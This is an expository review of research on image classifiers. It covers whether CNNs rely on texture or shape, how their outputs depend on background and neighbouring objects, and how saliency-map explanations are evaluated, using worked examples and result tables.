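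In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) object that tests with cue-conflict images favour texture answers from networks and shape answers from people. Style transfer copies colours and pieces of contour along with the texture, so an answer that matches the texture image may not depend on texture alone. It also applies the texture to the background, which gives the texture category a larger share of the picture. People chose their answers by clicking on icons of object outlines.

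The 2018 study offers some support for the objection about the background. In a control experiment, the networks' preference for texture was weaker when Geirhos and colleagues filled object silhouettes with texture and left the background white. The icons are less likely to explain the human result, because people told to ignore shape and answer by texture still showed a substantial shape bias.

Burgert and colleagues also argue that the test measures the wrong thing. It shows which cue wins when the two disagree, but in an ordinary photograph they agree, and a network might need the losing cue to get the answer right. They therefore weakened one cue at a time in 800 ImageNet photographs from 16 categories:

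- For global shape, they cut each photograph into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the pieces.
- For local shape, they did the same with a 6 by 6 grid, which leaves pieces about 37 pixels wide.
- For texture, they applied a bilateral filter, which smooths fine variation but preserves strong edges.
- For colour, they converted the photograph to grey.

Twenty people took part. Each saw only one version of any photograph and chose from a list of category names instead of icons. The table shows how much of the original accuracy remained.

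| | Global shape suppressed (%) | Local shape suppressed (%) | Texture suppressed (%) | Colour suppressed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| EfficientNet | 87.0 | 24.0 | 89.2 | 98.7 |
| ViT (transformer) | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 | 97.7 |
| CLIP (transformer trained with text) | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

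The standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy with texture suppressed and 83% with global shape suppressed, but only 28% with local shape suppressed, compared with 76% for people. Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape and have no inherent bias towards texture. Better training of the same architecture more than doubled the 28% figure, so this heavy reliance on local shape isn't inherent either.

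The comparison between texture and local shape is less secure because the operations differ in strength. Burgert and colleagues measured how much texture and shape each one left, on a scale where the original photograph scores 1. The filter left 0.52 of the texture, while the 6 by 6 shuffle left 0.18 of the shape. The ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy with about half of the texture still present, which is weak evidence of how accurate it would be with none.

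Besides removing local shape, shuffling breaks up the overall shape and adds ten straight seams across the picture, five in each direction. Networks that respond strongly to edges may react to these seams. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that suppression is incomplete and can introduce such artefacts.

The disagreement is also partly about words. The "clock texture" in the cue-conflict test is a photograph of many clocks, showing their dials and hands. Geirhos and colleagues count a network that outputs "clock" as following texture, but Burgert and colleagues would call the dials and hands local shape. Both descriptions fit a network that recognises small, distinctive parts of an object and makes little use of how they are arranged.

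The features a network relies on also depend on the task. When Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on other kinds of image, suppressing texture harmed performance most on aerial photographs, where classes such as fields and residential areas have characteristic surface patterns. The network relied more on colour for medical images and most on shape for ordinary photographs of objects.

### Unclear cues and misleading ratios

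*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) points out that people can hardly recognise one of the cues in many cue-conflict images. In one image, the texture of an elephant almost hides the shape of a keyboard. The researchers asked 88 people to name the shape or texture in individual images and measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. Kappa was 0.73 for the shapes and only 0.29 for the textures. If people cannot agree on what a texture shows, it is hard to interpret a network's failure to classify the image by that texture.

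The shape bias also does not measure how well a network recognises either cue. A network that classifies 8% of images by shape and 2% by texture has a shape bias of 80%, the same as a network that classifies 80% by shape and 20% by texture, although the second is ten times as sensitive to both cues. A rising shape bias may therefore mean that a network has become worse at recognising texture without becoming better at recognising shape. For example, when Kim and colleagues stored the numbers in several ResNets at lower and lower precision, the networks' shape bias rose while their ImageNet accuracy and their sensitivity to both cues fell.

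Limiting the possible answers can also distort the measured shape bias. If a network ranks "rabbit" first, "cat" second and "dog" third, a test that allows only "cat" and "dog" records "cat", as if the network had recognised one. When Kim and colleagues restricted the answers, convolutional networks named the shape in an average of 20% of cue-conflict images and the texture in 30%. With all 1,000 ImageNet classes allowed, the figures were 4% and 21%. Calculated from these averages, the shape bias (shape answers as a share of shape and texture answers) would be 40% in the first case and 16% in the second, for the same networks and images.

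Their replacement, REFINED-BIAS, has 6,000 images. Ten categories have a distinctive shape, such as hourglass, and ten have a distinctive texture, such as strawberry. The images show each cue in as pure a form as possible, and agreement between people rose to 0.98 for shape and 0.80 for texture. Instead of recording only whether the top answer is correct, the test uses the rank $r_i$ of the correct class among all of the network's answers for image $i$:

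$$\text{sensitivity}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{r_i}$$

If the correct class ranks first, second and fourth in three images, the sensitivity is (1 + 0.5 + 0.25)/3 = 0.58. Kim and colleagues calculate sensitivity separately for shape and texture, and define texture preference as texture sensitivity divided by the sum of the two. A standard ResNet-50 had a texture preference of 0.49, compared with 0.77 on the cue-conflict images.

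Reporting the two sensitivities separately is a clear improvement. The preference of 0.49 is harder to interpret, because shape and texture are tested on different categories. It compares how well the network recognises hourglasses by shape with how well it recognises strawberries by texture, so easier shapes or harder textures would change the result. The test also measures what a network can do with one cue alone, so it cannot show how much the network uses that cue in a photograph that contains both.

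Kim and colleagues compared 32 ResNet-50s trained in different ways and found that networks with higher ImageNet accuracy tended to be more sensitive to both texture and shape. Labelling a network as either a "texture network" or a "shape network" therefore seems rather artificial, since the better networks use both well.

### Matching the damage

Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, address the difference in strength between the suppression operations. A loss of accuracy depends on how much the network needs a cue, but also on how much useful information the operation destroys. To compare blurring with an operation that disrupts shape, they needed a common scale for the damage. Their Semantic Degradation Index (SDI) measures how much harder the categories become to tell apart:

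1. Describe each of 800 unaltered photographs with wavelets, which record how brightness and colour vary at several scales and in different parts of the image. This step involves no neural network.
2. Use these descriptions to find the directions that best separate the 16 categories.
3. Divide the spread between the categories by the spread within them. Call this ratio $J_{\text{clean}}$.
4. Alter the photographs, describe them in the same way, and calculate the ratio again along the same directions. Call it $J_{\text{altered}}$.

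The index is

$$\mathrm{SDI}=1-\frac{J_{\text{altered}}}{J_{\text{clean}}}$$

If the ratio falls from 2.0 to 1.2, the SDI is 0.4. Jiang and colleagues calculated the SDI for many strengths of Gaussian blur, which suppresses texture, and of grid distortion, which suppresses shape by smoothly warping the image. At similar SDI values, all five convolutional networks, including ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt, retained less accuracy under blur than under grid distortion. Jiang and colleagues conclude that these networks rely more on texture than on shape, at least for the operations they tested.

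Matching the damage is the right idea, but it accounts for less of the reversal than the conclusion suggests. Jiang and colleagues also replaced the shuffle and the bilateral filter, the two main operations Burgert and colleagues had used in their tests with people. At the representative settings Jiang and colleagues chose before any matching, blur already did more harm than distortion in four of the five networks. ResNet-50, for example, retained 64.1% of its accuracy under blur and 72.3% under distortion. Calculating the SDI for the original shuffle and filter would show how much of the change is due to matching.

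Grid distortion may also suppress shape only mildly. A warped image of a cat still shows eyes, ears and whiskers in roughly the right arrangement. To confirm that the distortion disrupts shape, Jiang and colleagues used measures that compare edges at the same positions before and after. But they also show that moving a photograph sideways by five pixels sharply lowers such measures without making the object any harder to recognise. Blur weakens edges as well as texture, so some of the loss under blur may be due to weaker shape cues.

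The SDI could have a similar weakness, because its wavelet descriptions depend on where in the image a pattern lies. Warping can therefore change them a great deal even if the cat remains obvious. The SDI would then overestimate the damage from distortion, and the matching would pair a mild distortion with a more harmful blur. Three other measures of category separation gave broadly similar trends, but they would share this problem if they used the same wavelet descriptions.

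Jiang and colleagues also calculated the directions and $J_{\text{clean}}$ from the same 800 photographs, using up to 512 dimensions. With so few images per dimension, the categories probably look better separated than they would in new photographs, so part of the SDI may reflect only that an image has changed. Fitting the directions on a separate set of photographs would correct this. Matching the operations by their effect on human accuracy would avoid the need for wavelets.

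### How one network can give all three results

The three kinds of experiment measure different quantities: preference when cues conflict, loss when one cue is suppressed, and loss when the estimated damage is equal. Even a very simple network can produce results that seem contradictory.

Suppose a network adds up its evidence for "cat". In an ordinary photograph of a cat, shape contributes 6 points and texture 8. The network classifies the image as "cat" if the total is above 9, and as another class otherwise. In a cue-conflict image, where shape and texture come from different categories, it classifies the image as whichever of the two has more points.

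| Image | Points from cat shape | Points from cat texture | Total for "cat" | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photograph | 6 | 8 | 14 | Cat |
| Cat shape, elephant texture worth 8 points | 6 | 0 | 6 | Elephant |
| Texture reduced by half | 6 | 4 | 10 | Cat |
| Shape reduced by five sixths | 1 | 8 | 9 | Another class |
| Texture reduced by three quarters | 6 | 2 | 8 | Another class |
| Shape reduced by three quarters | 1.5 | 8 | 9.5 | Cat |

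An image with conflicting shape and texture makes the network appear to rely on texture. In the experiment by Burgert and colleagues, halving the texture does not harm the network's performance, but removing most of the shape does. Jiang and colleagues found that this result reverses when each cue is reduced by three quarters. The network is the same in all three tests and needs both cues.

Real networks don't simply add two numbers, and shape and texture are not fully separable. The example shows only that the published results can all be correct. None of them gives a single number for how much a network relies on texture, because that depends on the images and on how strongly each operation alters them.

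### Later work in 2026

Papers from the autumn of 2026 still mostly start from the older view that networks rely on texture, and test it with cue conflict. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (October 2026) describes strong reliance on texture as typical of deep networks and reports that training with language shifts their answers towards shape. *The Shape of Events* (2026) is more useful for the dispute because it applies both cue conflict and patch shuffling to the same ResNet-34 networks, trained in different ways, so differences between models can't explain any conflicting results.

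*Mitigating Shortcut Learning* (2026) introduces a network that penalises reliance on texture. On cue-conflict images, it identified the shape in 29.8% of cases, compared with 19.1% for a ResNet-50, and the texture in 29.7%, compared with 55.1%. If these are percentages of all the images, the shape bias almost doubled, from 26% to 50%, but the share of images in which either cue was recognised fell from 74% to 60%. The shape bias alone does not show that more of the change came from following texture less often than from recognising shape more often.

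The main experiments in this dispute all used networks trained to recognise objects, or aerial and medical images, so they don't show how a scene network detects a bed. Training on scenes could encourage more reliance on texture, since forests, libraries and carpeted rooms have distinctive surfaces, but this is a guess. Researchers could test it directly with the object masks in ADE20K. They could replace the texture inside a bed's mask while keeping its outline and folds, or keep the fabric and change the outline, and measure how the bed's feature maps and the "bedroom" score change. They would need to choose the feature maps on other photographs first, and match the strength of the two changes, perhaps by how often people still recognise the bed.

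## Reliance on neighbouring objects and background

Xie and colleagues selected feature maps for the chair and the stairs in their bedroom photograph. These maps also extended onto the nearby wall, floor and door, which lowered both recognition scores. This overlap can have two different causes, and the score is the same whichever is responsible.

### An imprecise map or a response to the neighbour

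The map may be imprecise. Receptive fields can extend past the chair, deconvolution redraws edges whether or not they affected the activation, and class activation maps are coarse. In these cases the network responds to the chair, and the piece of wall in the map is an artefact of the method.

But the network may really respond to the neighbour. A feature map might respond to the line where the wall meets the floor, or to a chair only when there is a floor beneath it. In that case, the spill correctly shows what the network responds to. The greedy algorithm makes this fairly likely, because a map that responds to any straight line will cover both chair legs and skirting boards.

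Editing the photograph can separate the two causes. The experimenter removes the neighbour and keeps the object, then does the reverse, and each time records the activation at the position where the unit had responded most strongly. Here are invented results for three units whose maps all cover both a chair and the door beside it:

| | Original photograph | Door removed | Chair removed |
|---|---|---|---|
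| Unit A | 10 | 9.5 | 1 |
| Unit B | 10 | 2 | 9 |
| Unit C | 10 | 3 | 3 |

Unit A responds to the chair, so the door appears in its map only because the map is imprecise. Unit B responds to the door, and unit C responds only when both objects are present. The effect on the class score has to be measured separately, because later layers may give all three units little weight.

Any edit also changes the picture in unintended ways. The grey square in Zeiler and Fergus's occlusion test, for example, added four sharp edges. A fair test therefore needs a control edit with the same side effects. The studies below differ a good deal in how well they provide one.

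### Removing objects from a scene

In *Not Using the Car to See the Sidewalk*, Shetty, Schiele and Fritz (2018) removed objects from photographs one at a time and filled the gaps by inpainting, in which a program generates plausible content for a missing region. They first tested a classifier based on VGG-19 that lists which of 80 kinds of object appear in a photograph. The photographs came from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with outlined objects.

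Let $S_c(I)$ be the score for object $c$ in photograph $I$, and let $I-j$ be the photograph with object $j$ removed. A classifier that recognises $c$ by its appearance should satisfy

$$S_c(I-j)\ \ge\ S_c(I-c)\qquad\text{for every neighbour } j$$

because $c$ is still present on the left and missing on the right. In 34% of cases, the classifier broke this rule for at least one neighbour. Each additional neighbour is another chance to break it, so crowded photographs push this figure up. When Shetty and colleagues used the average score over all the neighbours instead, the rate was 24%.

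The rule failed for computer mice in more than 90% of cases, although the classifier's average precision for mice was 0.88. In one photograph, the "keyboard" score was 4.67 when only the keyboard was removed and 1.99 when only the monitors were removed. Ordinary test photographs rarely reveal this reliance on nearby objects, presumably because most mice and keyboards in them are on a desk with a computer.

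A second experiment used ADE20K and a network that assigns every pixel to a category. Removing a car noticeably changed the region labelled as road in 21% of cases and the region labelled as pavement in 22%. Unedited photographs showed a similar dependence, with the network's intersection over union for pavements at 0.67 in photographs with cars and 0.40 in those without. Streets without cars may be harder to label for other reasons, but this result and the removal experiment support each other. The effects of removal were also concentrated in a few pairs of categories, whereas faults in the inpainting should have affected nearly all of them.

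Shetty and colleagues then added edited photographs to the training set. The share of cases that broke the rule fell from 34% to 25%, and from 95% to about 36% for mice. Average precision did not fall, so the classifier had not needed to rely so heavily on neighbouring objects.

Inpainting works badly on large regions, so Shetty and colleagues removed only objects that filled less than 30% of the image and left out surfaces such as walls. Much of the chair's spill fell on such surfaces, which limits how far the method applies to the chair.

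*Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025) examines a detector of harbour seals in images of ice. It reports that replacing the seals with ice ended all detections in 36 of 44 images, so the detector mostly relied on the animals. In some images, however, removing one seal raised the detector's confidence in another.

### Exchanging the background

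Inpainting can put back some of what the experimenter removed. A program trained on photographs may learn that an insect is the most likely thing to fill a gap in a flower. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) therefore covered the gaps with repeated strips of the surrounding background instead of using learned inpainting. They cut objects out of ImageNet photographs in nine broad classes, such as dog, bird and insect, and pasted them onto backgrounds from other photographs.

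In one test set, each new background came from a photograph of the same class as the object. In another, it came from a random class. The objects in both sets have the same rough edges, so the difference in accuracy measures the effect of the background's class. The results for ResNet-50 were:

| Test photographs | Trained on ImageNet, accuracy (%) | Trained on the nine classes, accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
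| Original | 96.2 | 96.3 |
| Background from the same class | 82.3 | 89.9 |
| Background from a random class | 76.3 | 75.6 |
| Difference between the last two | 6.0 | 14.3 |

Without the same-class control, the network trained on ImageNet would seem to lose 20 points because of unsuitable backgrounds. It loses about 14 of those points even when the background comes from the right class, so those 14 come from the cutting and pasting or from finer details of the original setting. Across all the networks tested, the difference that remained with this control was 6 to 14 points after training on ImageNet and 13 to 22 points after training on the nine classes.

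Two of the paper's better-known results lack this control. Xiao and colleagues report that a network needed the background for 35% of the images, meaning it classified the original image correctly but misclassified the object when it was pasted onto a random background. The pasting itself must have caused some of those errors. They also found that for 87.5% of the objects, at least one background could make a network predict the background's class. This is a worst-case figure because it depends on searching for the most damaging background for each object.

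Backgrounds contain a lot of information. Networks trained on backgrounds alone reached about 40% to 50% accuracy, compared with 11% for guessing. However, the size of the covered area still gives a clue to what was there. A network trained only on objects against black scored about 23% on the images without objects, which Xiao and colleagues attribute to the size of the covered area.

### Transplanting an elephant

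Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018), in *The Elephant in the Room*, added objects instead of removing them. They pasted an elephant into different positions in a photograph of a living room and ran an object detector, a network that draws labelled boxes around objects, on each version. The detector missed the elephant at some positions and labelled it a chair at one. It also stopped detecting a cup and a book elsewhere in the room, and changed the label of a chair to couch.

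To measure how common this is, they moved transplanted objects across 29 photographs in steps of five pixels and compared the new boxes with the original ones. They counted a position as affected if the average overlap of matching boxes fell below 0.5. This happened at 20.6% of positions, but at only 4.5% when the transplanted object covered none of the originals. Most of the disruption therefore came from transplanted objects covering the original ones, which is much less surprising than an effect on distant objects.

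Even the 4.5% may not all come from the features. Detectors finish by deleting boxes that overlap too much, so if one box disappears, another can be kept, and a chain of such changes can reach a distant part of the image.

Rosenfeld and colleagues ran another experiment similar to the test proposed for the chair. A detector had labelled a partly hidden cat as a zebra. Blanking everything outside the detector's box did not change the label, but also blanking the non-cat pixels inside it changed the label to "cat". When they filled the area outside the box with random noise instead, the label became "dog". Pixels near the cat had therefore caused the original error, and pixels further away could cause a new one. This is one photograph, and noise is a strange background, but the result shows that the two causes of spill are related. A wide receptive field makes a map imprecise and also allows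 a neighbouring object to affect the activation, though only editing a given photograph can show whether the neighbour affected it there.

### Finding shortcuts with heat maps

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in one collection of images but is not reliably connected to the object elsewhere. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, found one in PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. They used layer-wise relevance propagation to draw heat maps for a classifier based on Fisher vectors, an older technique than deep networks. For some photographs of horses, the map was brightest over a small tag in the lower left corner that named the picture's source. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag.

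They confirmed the shortcut by editing images. Cutting out the tag greatly weakened the evidence for "horse", and pasting a tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the prediction from "car" to "horse". A deep network they had fine-tuned on the same dataset relied mainly on the horse and rider, and removing the tag hardly changed its output.

The deep network had a different shortcut, which people had missed when they looked through its heat maps. Lapuschkin and colleagues found it by shrinking the maps to a common size, grouping similar ones with a program and inspecting the groups. In one group of aeroplane photographs, the maps highlighted the padding added at the borders to make the images square. This padding was mostly plain blue for aeroplanes, and filling it differently strongly affected the network's output.

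The tag and the padding were easy to recognise once someone looked in the right place, because they lie well away from the horse or aeroplane. A neighbouring object that touches the main one is harder to identify. In *Salient ImageNet*, Singla and Feizi (2021) show a heat map that covers both a cougar and some wires. To find out which mattered, they altered the photograph to increase the unit's activation, which made the wires more prominent.

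Singla and Feizi also counted such features across part of ImageNet:

1. They chose 232 classes and, for each, the five units in a ResNet-50's last hidden layer that contributed most to the class score. This network had special training against deliberately misleading images, which tends to make units easier to interpret.
2. Online workers saw the five images that activated each unit most, with heat maps and altered versions. They judged whether the unit responded to the object itself, a separate object or the background.
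3. For each unit, Singla and Feizi took 65 images of the class, added noise where the unit's heat map was bright, and measured how much accuracy other networks lost.

The workers judged 160 of the 1,160 units to respond to something other than the object. At least one unit did so in 93 of the 232 classes, and all five units did for "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seat belt". This 40% share of classes is not an estimate for all of ImageNet, because the sample consisted of classes that are unusually easy or hard for networks to classify.

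An ordinary ResNet-50 correctly classified 95.4% of photographs of drakes (male ducks). Adding noise to regions such as the water lowered its accuracy by at least 41.5 percentage points, while adding noise to parts of the bird lowered it by at most 4.6. Noise may disrupt smooth water more than patterned feathers, which would exaggerate the difference. Singla and Feizi found similar trends when they matched the overall amount of noise, but the same amount can still disrupt some surfaces more than others.

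The size and position of the object also matter. *Corner Cases* (2025) reports that after the labelled objects were erased from ImageNet photographs, networks still named the class most often for classes whose objects are typically small and off-centre. This is partly to be expected, because small objects leave more of the background visible. It is still a reason for caution with scene photographs, where most objects are small.

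### When context is legitimate evidence

Workers in the Salient ImageNet study judged whether a feature belonged to the object, but a feature outside the object can still be good evidence for it. For example, Shetty and colleagues found that removing a plant changed the label of its pot in half of the cases, often to "trash can". They consider this dependence on the plant harmless because an empty pot looks like a trash can.

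*Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition* (Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas, 2025) gives examples of both essential and misleading context. The owners standing beside a dog may be the only way to tell which dog it is. In a photograph of a cheetah after a rare snowfall in South Africa, the snow is misleading because it suggests a snow leopard.

The objects in a scene help define it. A bedroom has a bed and usually a lamp, a wardrobe and some walls, so a network's "bedroom" score can reasonably fall when the lamp disappears. Objects common to many scenes may be poor evidence, as Xie and colleagues suspected of floors and ceilings, but they are still part of the scene. A source tag in the corner of the image is not part of the scene, and a network that relied on one would fail on photographs from other sources.

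A unit's response can help the network recognise a scene even when it misleads us about which object the unit detects. If a unit labelled "chair" responds to the skirting board, the label is wrong, even if skirting boards help the network distinguish a bedroom from a street. The chair's low recognition score is evidence against the label, but it doesn't show whether the network was right to use the wall.

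### Context in current networks

Recent studies have replaced the choice between a matching and a random background with a graded scale. Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, pasted ImageNet objects onto 1,137 backgrounds from which they had erased the original object. They measured how unrelated two classes are by comparing the weights $u_i$ and $u_j$ that a classifier's final layer uses for them:

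$$D_{ij}=1-\frac{u_i\cdot u_j}{\lVert u_i\rVert\,\lVert u_j\rVert}$$

The value is 0 if the weights point in the same direction and grows as they diverge. The researchers combined this measure across ten classifiers and used it to rank the objects for each background, from most to least similar to its original object.

Accuracy fell steadily as this distance increased, by about 9 to 19 points in total, in all 35 networks, which included convolutional networks, transformers and models trained on images with text. With no object in the picture, six representative networks still named the missing object in 13.3% of cases on average, compared with about 0.1% for guessing among 1,000 classes. Distances taken from a dictionary's hierarchy of word meanings gave differently shaped curves, so the steady fall depends on how one defines "unrelated".

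Bersch and colleagues also examined the transformer ViT-B/16, which divides the image into patches and collects information from them in a summary vector. In some of its errors, many patches indicated the correct object but the summary vector did not. A rule that used the layout of the patches to choose between the two leading answers raised accuracy by 5.7 points, although they tuned and tested it on the same images. Most of the fall in accuracy at large distances occurred simply because few patches contained any evidence of the object. A convolutional network has no such summary vector, so it is unclear whether a similar mismatch occurs there.

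The averages hide large differences between objects. Li (2026), in *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images*, pasted eight kinds of object onto eight kinds of background. The table shows part of the result for 20 classifiers, as the change in accuracy compared with the same objects on plain grey:

| Object | Clouds (points) | Sea (points) | Grass (points) | Building (points) |
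|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aeroplane | −4.2 | −36.5 | −44.1 | −51.3 |
| Cat | −8.0 | −23.7 | −23.9 | −13.5 |
| Truck | −1.3 | −21.4 | −18.9 | −6.5 |
| Train | −1.8 | −3.8 | −3.6 | +1.3 |
| Dog | +0.2 | +0.4 | +0.3 | −2.1 |

Clutter could explain why aeroplanes are harder to recognise in front of buildings than in front of clouds, but it is unlikely to be the only reason, because snow and concrete walls are fairly plain and also reduce recognition by 30 and 27 points. The near-zero effects for dogs may be partly due to ImageNet's large number of dog breeds. Li adds up the probabilities of all of an object's classes, so an uncertain classifier may favour "dog" on any background.

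Li then chose the pairing of objects and backgrounds that was hardest for these 20 classifiers and tested other classifiers on it, using new photographs. As a control, Li pasted each object back into its own photograph and kept only the 14 classifiers whose number of correct answers hardly changed. Their accuracy was 43.7% on the chosen pairing and 50.3% on random pairings. Aeroplanes on buildings and trucks on the sea accounted for most of the difference.

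Object detectors still depend on context too. In *ContextShift*, Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar (2026) tested five detectors, both convolutional and transformer-based, on single objects whose backgrounds had been replaced. The number of missed objects rose by 90–227%, while false detections fell. The detectors usually proposed no suitable box, rather than one with low confidence.

Unlike the classifiers, these detectors did best when the object and the place were neither strongly associated nor strongly mismatched. Pasting cannot be the only cause, because the same pattern appeared in unedited photographs, where the detectors missed 29% to 66% more objects in the least typical settings than in moderately typical ones, and 8% to 23% more in the most typical settings. The two studies do not necessarily conflict, because Zlotnikov and colleagues measured how often objects and places occur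 together, while Bersch and colleagues compared the weights of classifiers.

Some recent systems depend on the background much less than others. *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (2026) compares a classifier built from an image generator with OpenCLIP, an open-source version of CLIP. Changing the background lowered the generator-based classifier's accuracy by 15 to 19 points and OpenCLIP's by only about 2. Reliance on the background also varies with the training images. In *Evaluating Contextual Bias in CNN Image Classification* (2026), four convolutional designs classified patches that were mostly background better than chance in six of eight farming datasets, but not in the other two.

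Training on edited photographs still helps, as it did in 2018. When Zlotnikov and colleagues added about 11,000 of them to a current detector's training set, the detector missed 8.9% to 21.1% fewer objects in ordinary photographs, depending on the type of edit.

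## Testing whether a map is right

What a good score for a saliency map means depends on what the map is compared with. Comparing it with object masks tests only localisation. Removing the pixels it marks tests faithfulness, or whether the network's answer depends on those pixels, but also produces pictures unlike any the network trained on. Artificial images can avoid this problem because their makers know which parts matter, although a method that works on them may not work on photographs.

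### The pointing game

The pointing game, which Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*, tests only the brightest pixel of a map. For each category in a photograph, they counted a hit if that pixel lay on an object of that category. The score is the percentage of hits, averaged over the categories. They allowed a margin of 15 pixels around each object, because the coarsest maps had only seven cells along the shorter side of the image.

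The table shows their results for GoogLeNet. In the difficult photographs, the category fills less than a quarter of the image and at least one other category is present.

| Map | PASCAL VOC, all (%) | PASCAL VOC, difficult (%) | COCO, all (%) | COCO, difficult (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre of the image (no network) | 69.5 | 42.6 | 27.7 | 19.4 |
| Deconvolution, improved version | 74.3 | 49.4 | 35.7 | 27.9 |
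| Gradient map | 79.3 | 61.4 | 42.6 | 36.3 |
| Class activation map | 80.8 | 61.9 | 41.6 | 35.0 |
| Contrastive excitation backprop | 85.1 | 72.3 | 53.8 | 48.3 |

Always pointing at the centre of the picture scores 69.5% on PASCAL VOC, so deconvolution's 74.3% is only about five points better than a rule that ignores what the picture shows. The VOC annotations are also boxes, which are easier to hit than outlines.

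Zhang and colleagues' excitation backprop matches a version of layer-wise relevance propagation that tends to lose information about the class. To recover this information, they reversed the sign of every weight leading into the class score, drew a second map for this "non-elephant" score, and subtracted it from the "elephant" map, which cancels whatever the two maps have in common. The subtraction raised excitation backprop's score on the difficult VOC photographs from 60.4% to 72.3%, and deconvolution's from 49.4% to 67.7%. Deconvolution images therefore contain some information about the class, but the part that all classes share normally hides it.

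Zhang and colleagues also used the maps to draw boxes around the main objects in ImageNet photographs. The contrastive maps failed on 57.0% of the images, compared with 38.7% for excitation backprop without the subtraction and 41.6% for both the gradient map and deconvolution. A contrastive map usually marks only the most distinctive part of an object, which is enough for the pointing game but makes the box too small. The two tests rank the methods in nearly opposite orders, although both use human annotations.

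### Saliency share and overlap

Another measure is the share of a map's total brightness that falls inside the object mask $B$. If $R_p$ is the map's value at pixel $p$, then

$$\text{saliency share}=\frac{\sum_{p\in B}R_p}{\sum_{p}R_p}$$

Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, prefer this to intersection over union because a classifier may use only part of an object, and a correct map would then cover only that part. They also use a version that depends only on how the pixels rank by brightness, so a few extreme values cannot dominate the result. For an object of 400 pixels, it counts how many of the map's 400 brightest pixels lie inside the mask.

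All these measures can give good scores to maps that contain no information about the network. Take a picture 100 pixels wide and 100 high, with a bed of 3,000 pixels around and below the centre and a lamp of 400 pixels in a corner. A fixed square of 40 by 40 pixels in the centre has 1,200 of its 1,600 pixels on the bed:

| Map | Object | Pointing game | Saliency share | Intersection over union |
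|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central square | Bed | Hit | 0.75 | 0.35 |
| Central square | Lamp | Miss | 0 | 0 |
| Equal brightness everywhere | Bed | 30% chance of a hit | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Equal brightness everywhere | Lamp | 4% chance of a hit | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| One pixel on the object | Bed | Hit | 1.00 | 0.0003 |
| One pixel on the object | Lamp | Hit | 1.00 | 0.0025 |

The central square does well on the bed because the bed is large and near the middle. A fixed blob came within two points of deconvolution on ImageNet for the same reason. Scenes are a harder test because they contain many small objects away from the centre, but only if the results for beds and lamps are reported separately, or at least next to those of a fixed map.

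In *SL-CBM*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tried to stop maps from scoring well by marking large regions. They divide the overlap by the area of the marked region instead of the area of the union. But the marked region is never larger than the union, so the new score is never lower than the old one. A map that marks everything still gets 0.30 for the bed, and one that marks a single correct pixel now gets 1. The change can also reverse a comparison between methods. For concepts such as horns, their own method scored 16.2% against a competitor's 17.1% on ordinary overlap, but 44.6% against 39.3% on the new measure.

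### Deletion and insertion

*RISE* (2018) proposed two tests of faithfulness. The deletion test removes pixels in order of their brightness in the map, brightest first, and records the class probability after each step. If the map is right, the probability should fall quickly, so a small area under the probability curve is good. The insertion test starts from an empty image and adds the pixels in the same order, so a large area is good.

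For example, suppose the probability of "bedroom" starts at 0.9. With one map, removing the pixels a quarter at a time lowers it to 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. With another map, it falls to 0.8, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. Joining the points with straight lines gives areas under the curves of 0.25 and 0.53, so the first map is better by this test.

The two tests can rank maps differently. *Making Sense of Dependence*, a 2022 paper on black-box explanations, used one method to produce maps on grids of several sizes for 1,000 ImageNet photographs. As the grid became finer, the deletion score improved from 0.097 to 0.090, but the insertion score worsened from 0.402 to 0.340. The paper prefers deletion because its early steps use images close to the original photograph, whereas insertion starts from a black picture.

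Even deletion soon produces images very unlike ordinary photographs. A photograph of a bedroom with hundreds of black holes may get a low score whichever pixels are missing, because the network has never seen such a picture. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured this effect by replacing a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. The accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, but a new ResNet-50 trained on photographs damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels therefore contained enough information to recognise most of the images, and the ordinary network failed largely because the damaged photographs were unlike those it was trained on.

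### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues turned this comparison into a test called ROAR (remove and retrain):

1. Draw a saliency map for every training and test image.
2. Replace the brightest 10% of each map's pixels in the photograph with the average colour. Make further versions with 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% replaced.
3. Train a new network from scratch on each version, and measure its accuracy on test images altered in the same way. Repeat the training five times.
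4. Compare the results with those for randomly chosen pixels and for pixels chosen by an edge detector.

Testing 18 ways of ranking pixels on three image collections took 1,350 training runs. The gradient map, guided backpropagation and integrated gradients did no better than ranking pixels at random. Ordinary SmoothGrad did worse than a single map, but squaring the maps before averaging them did far better than random.

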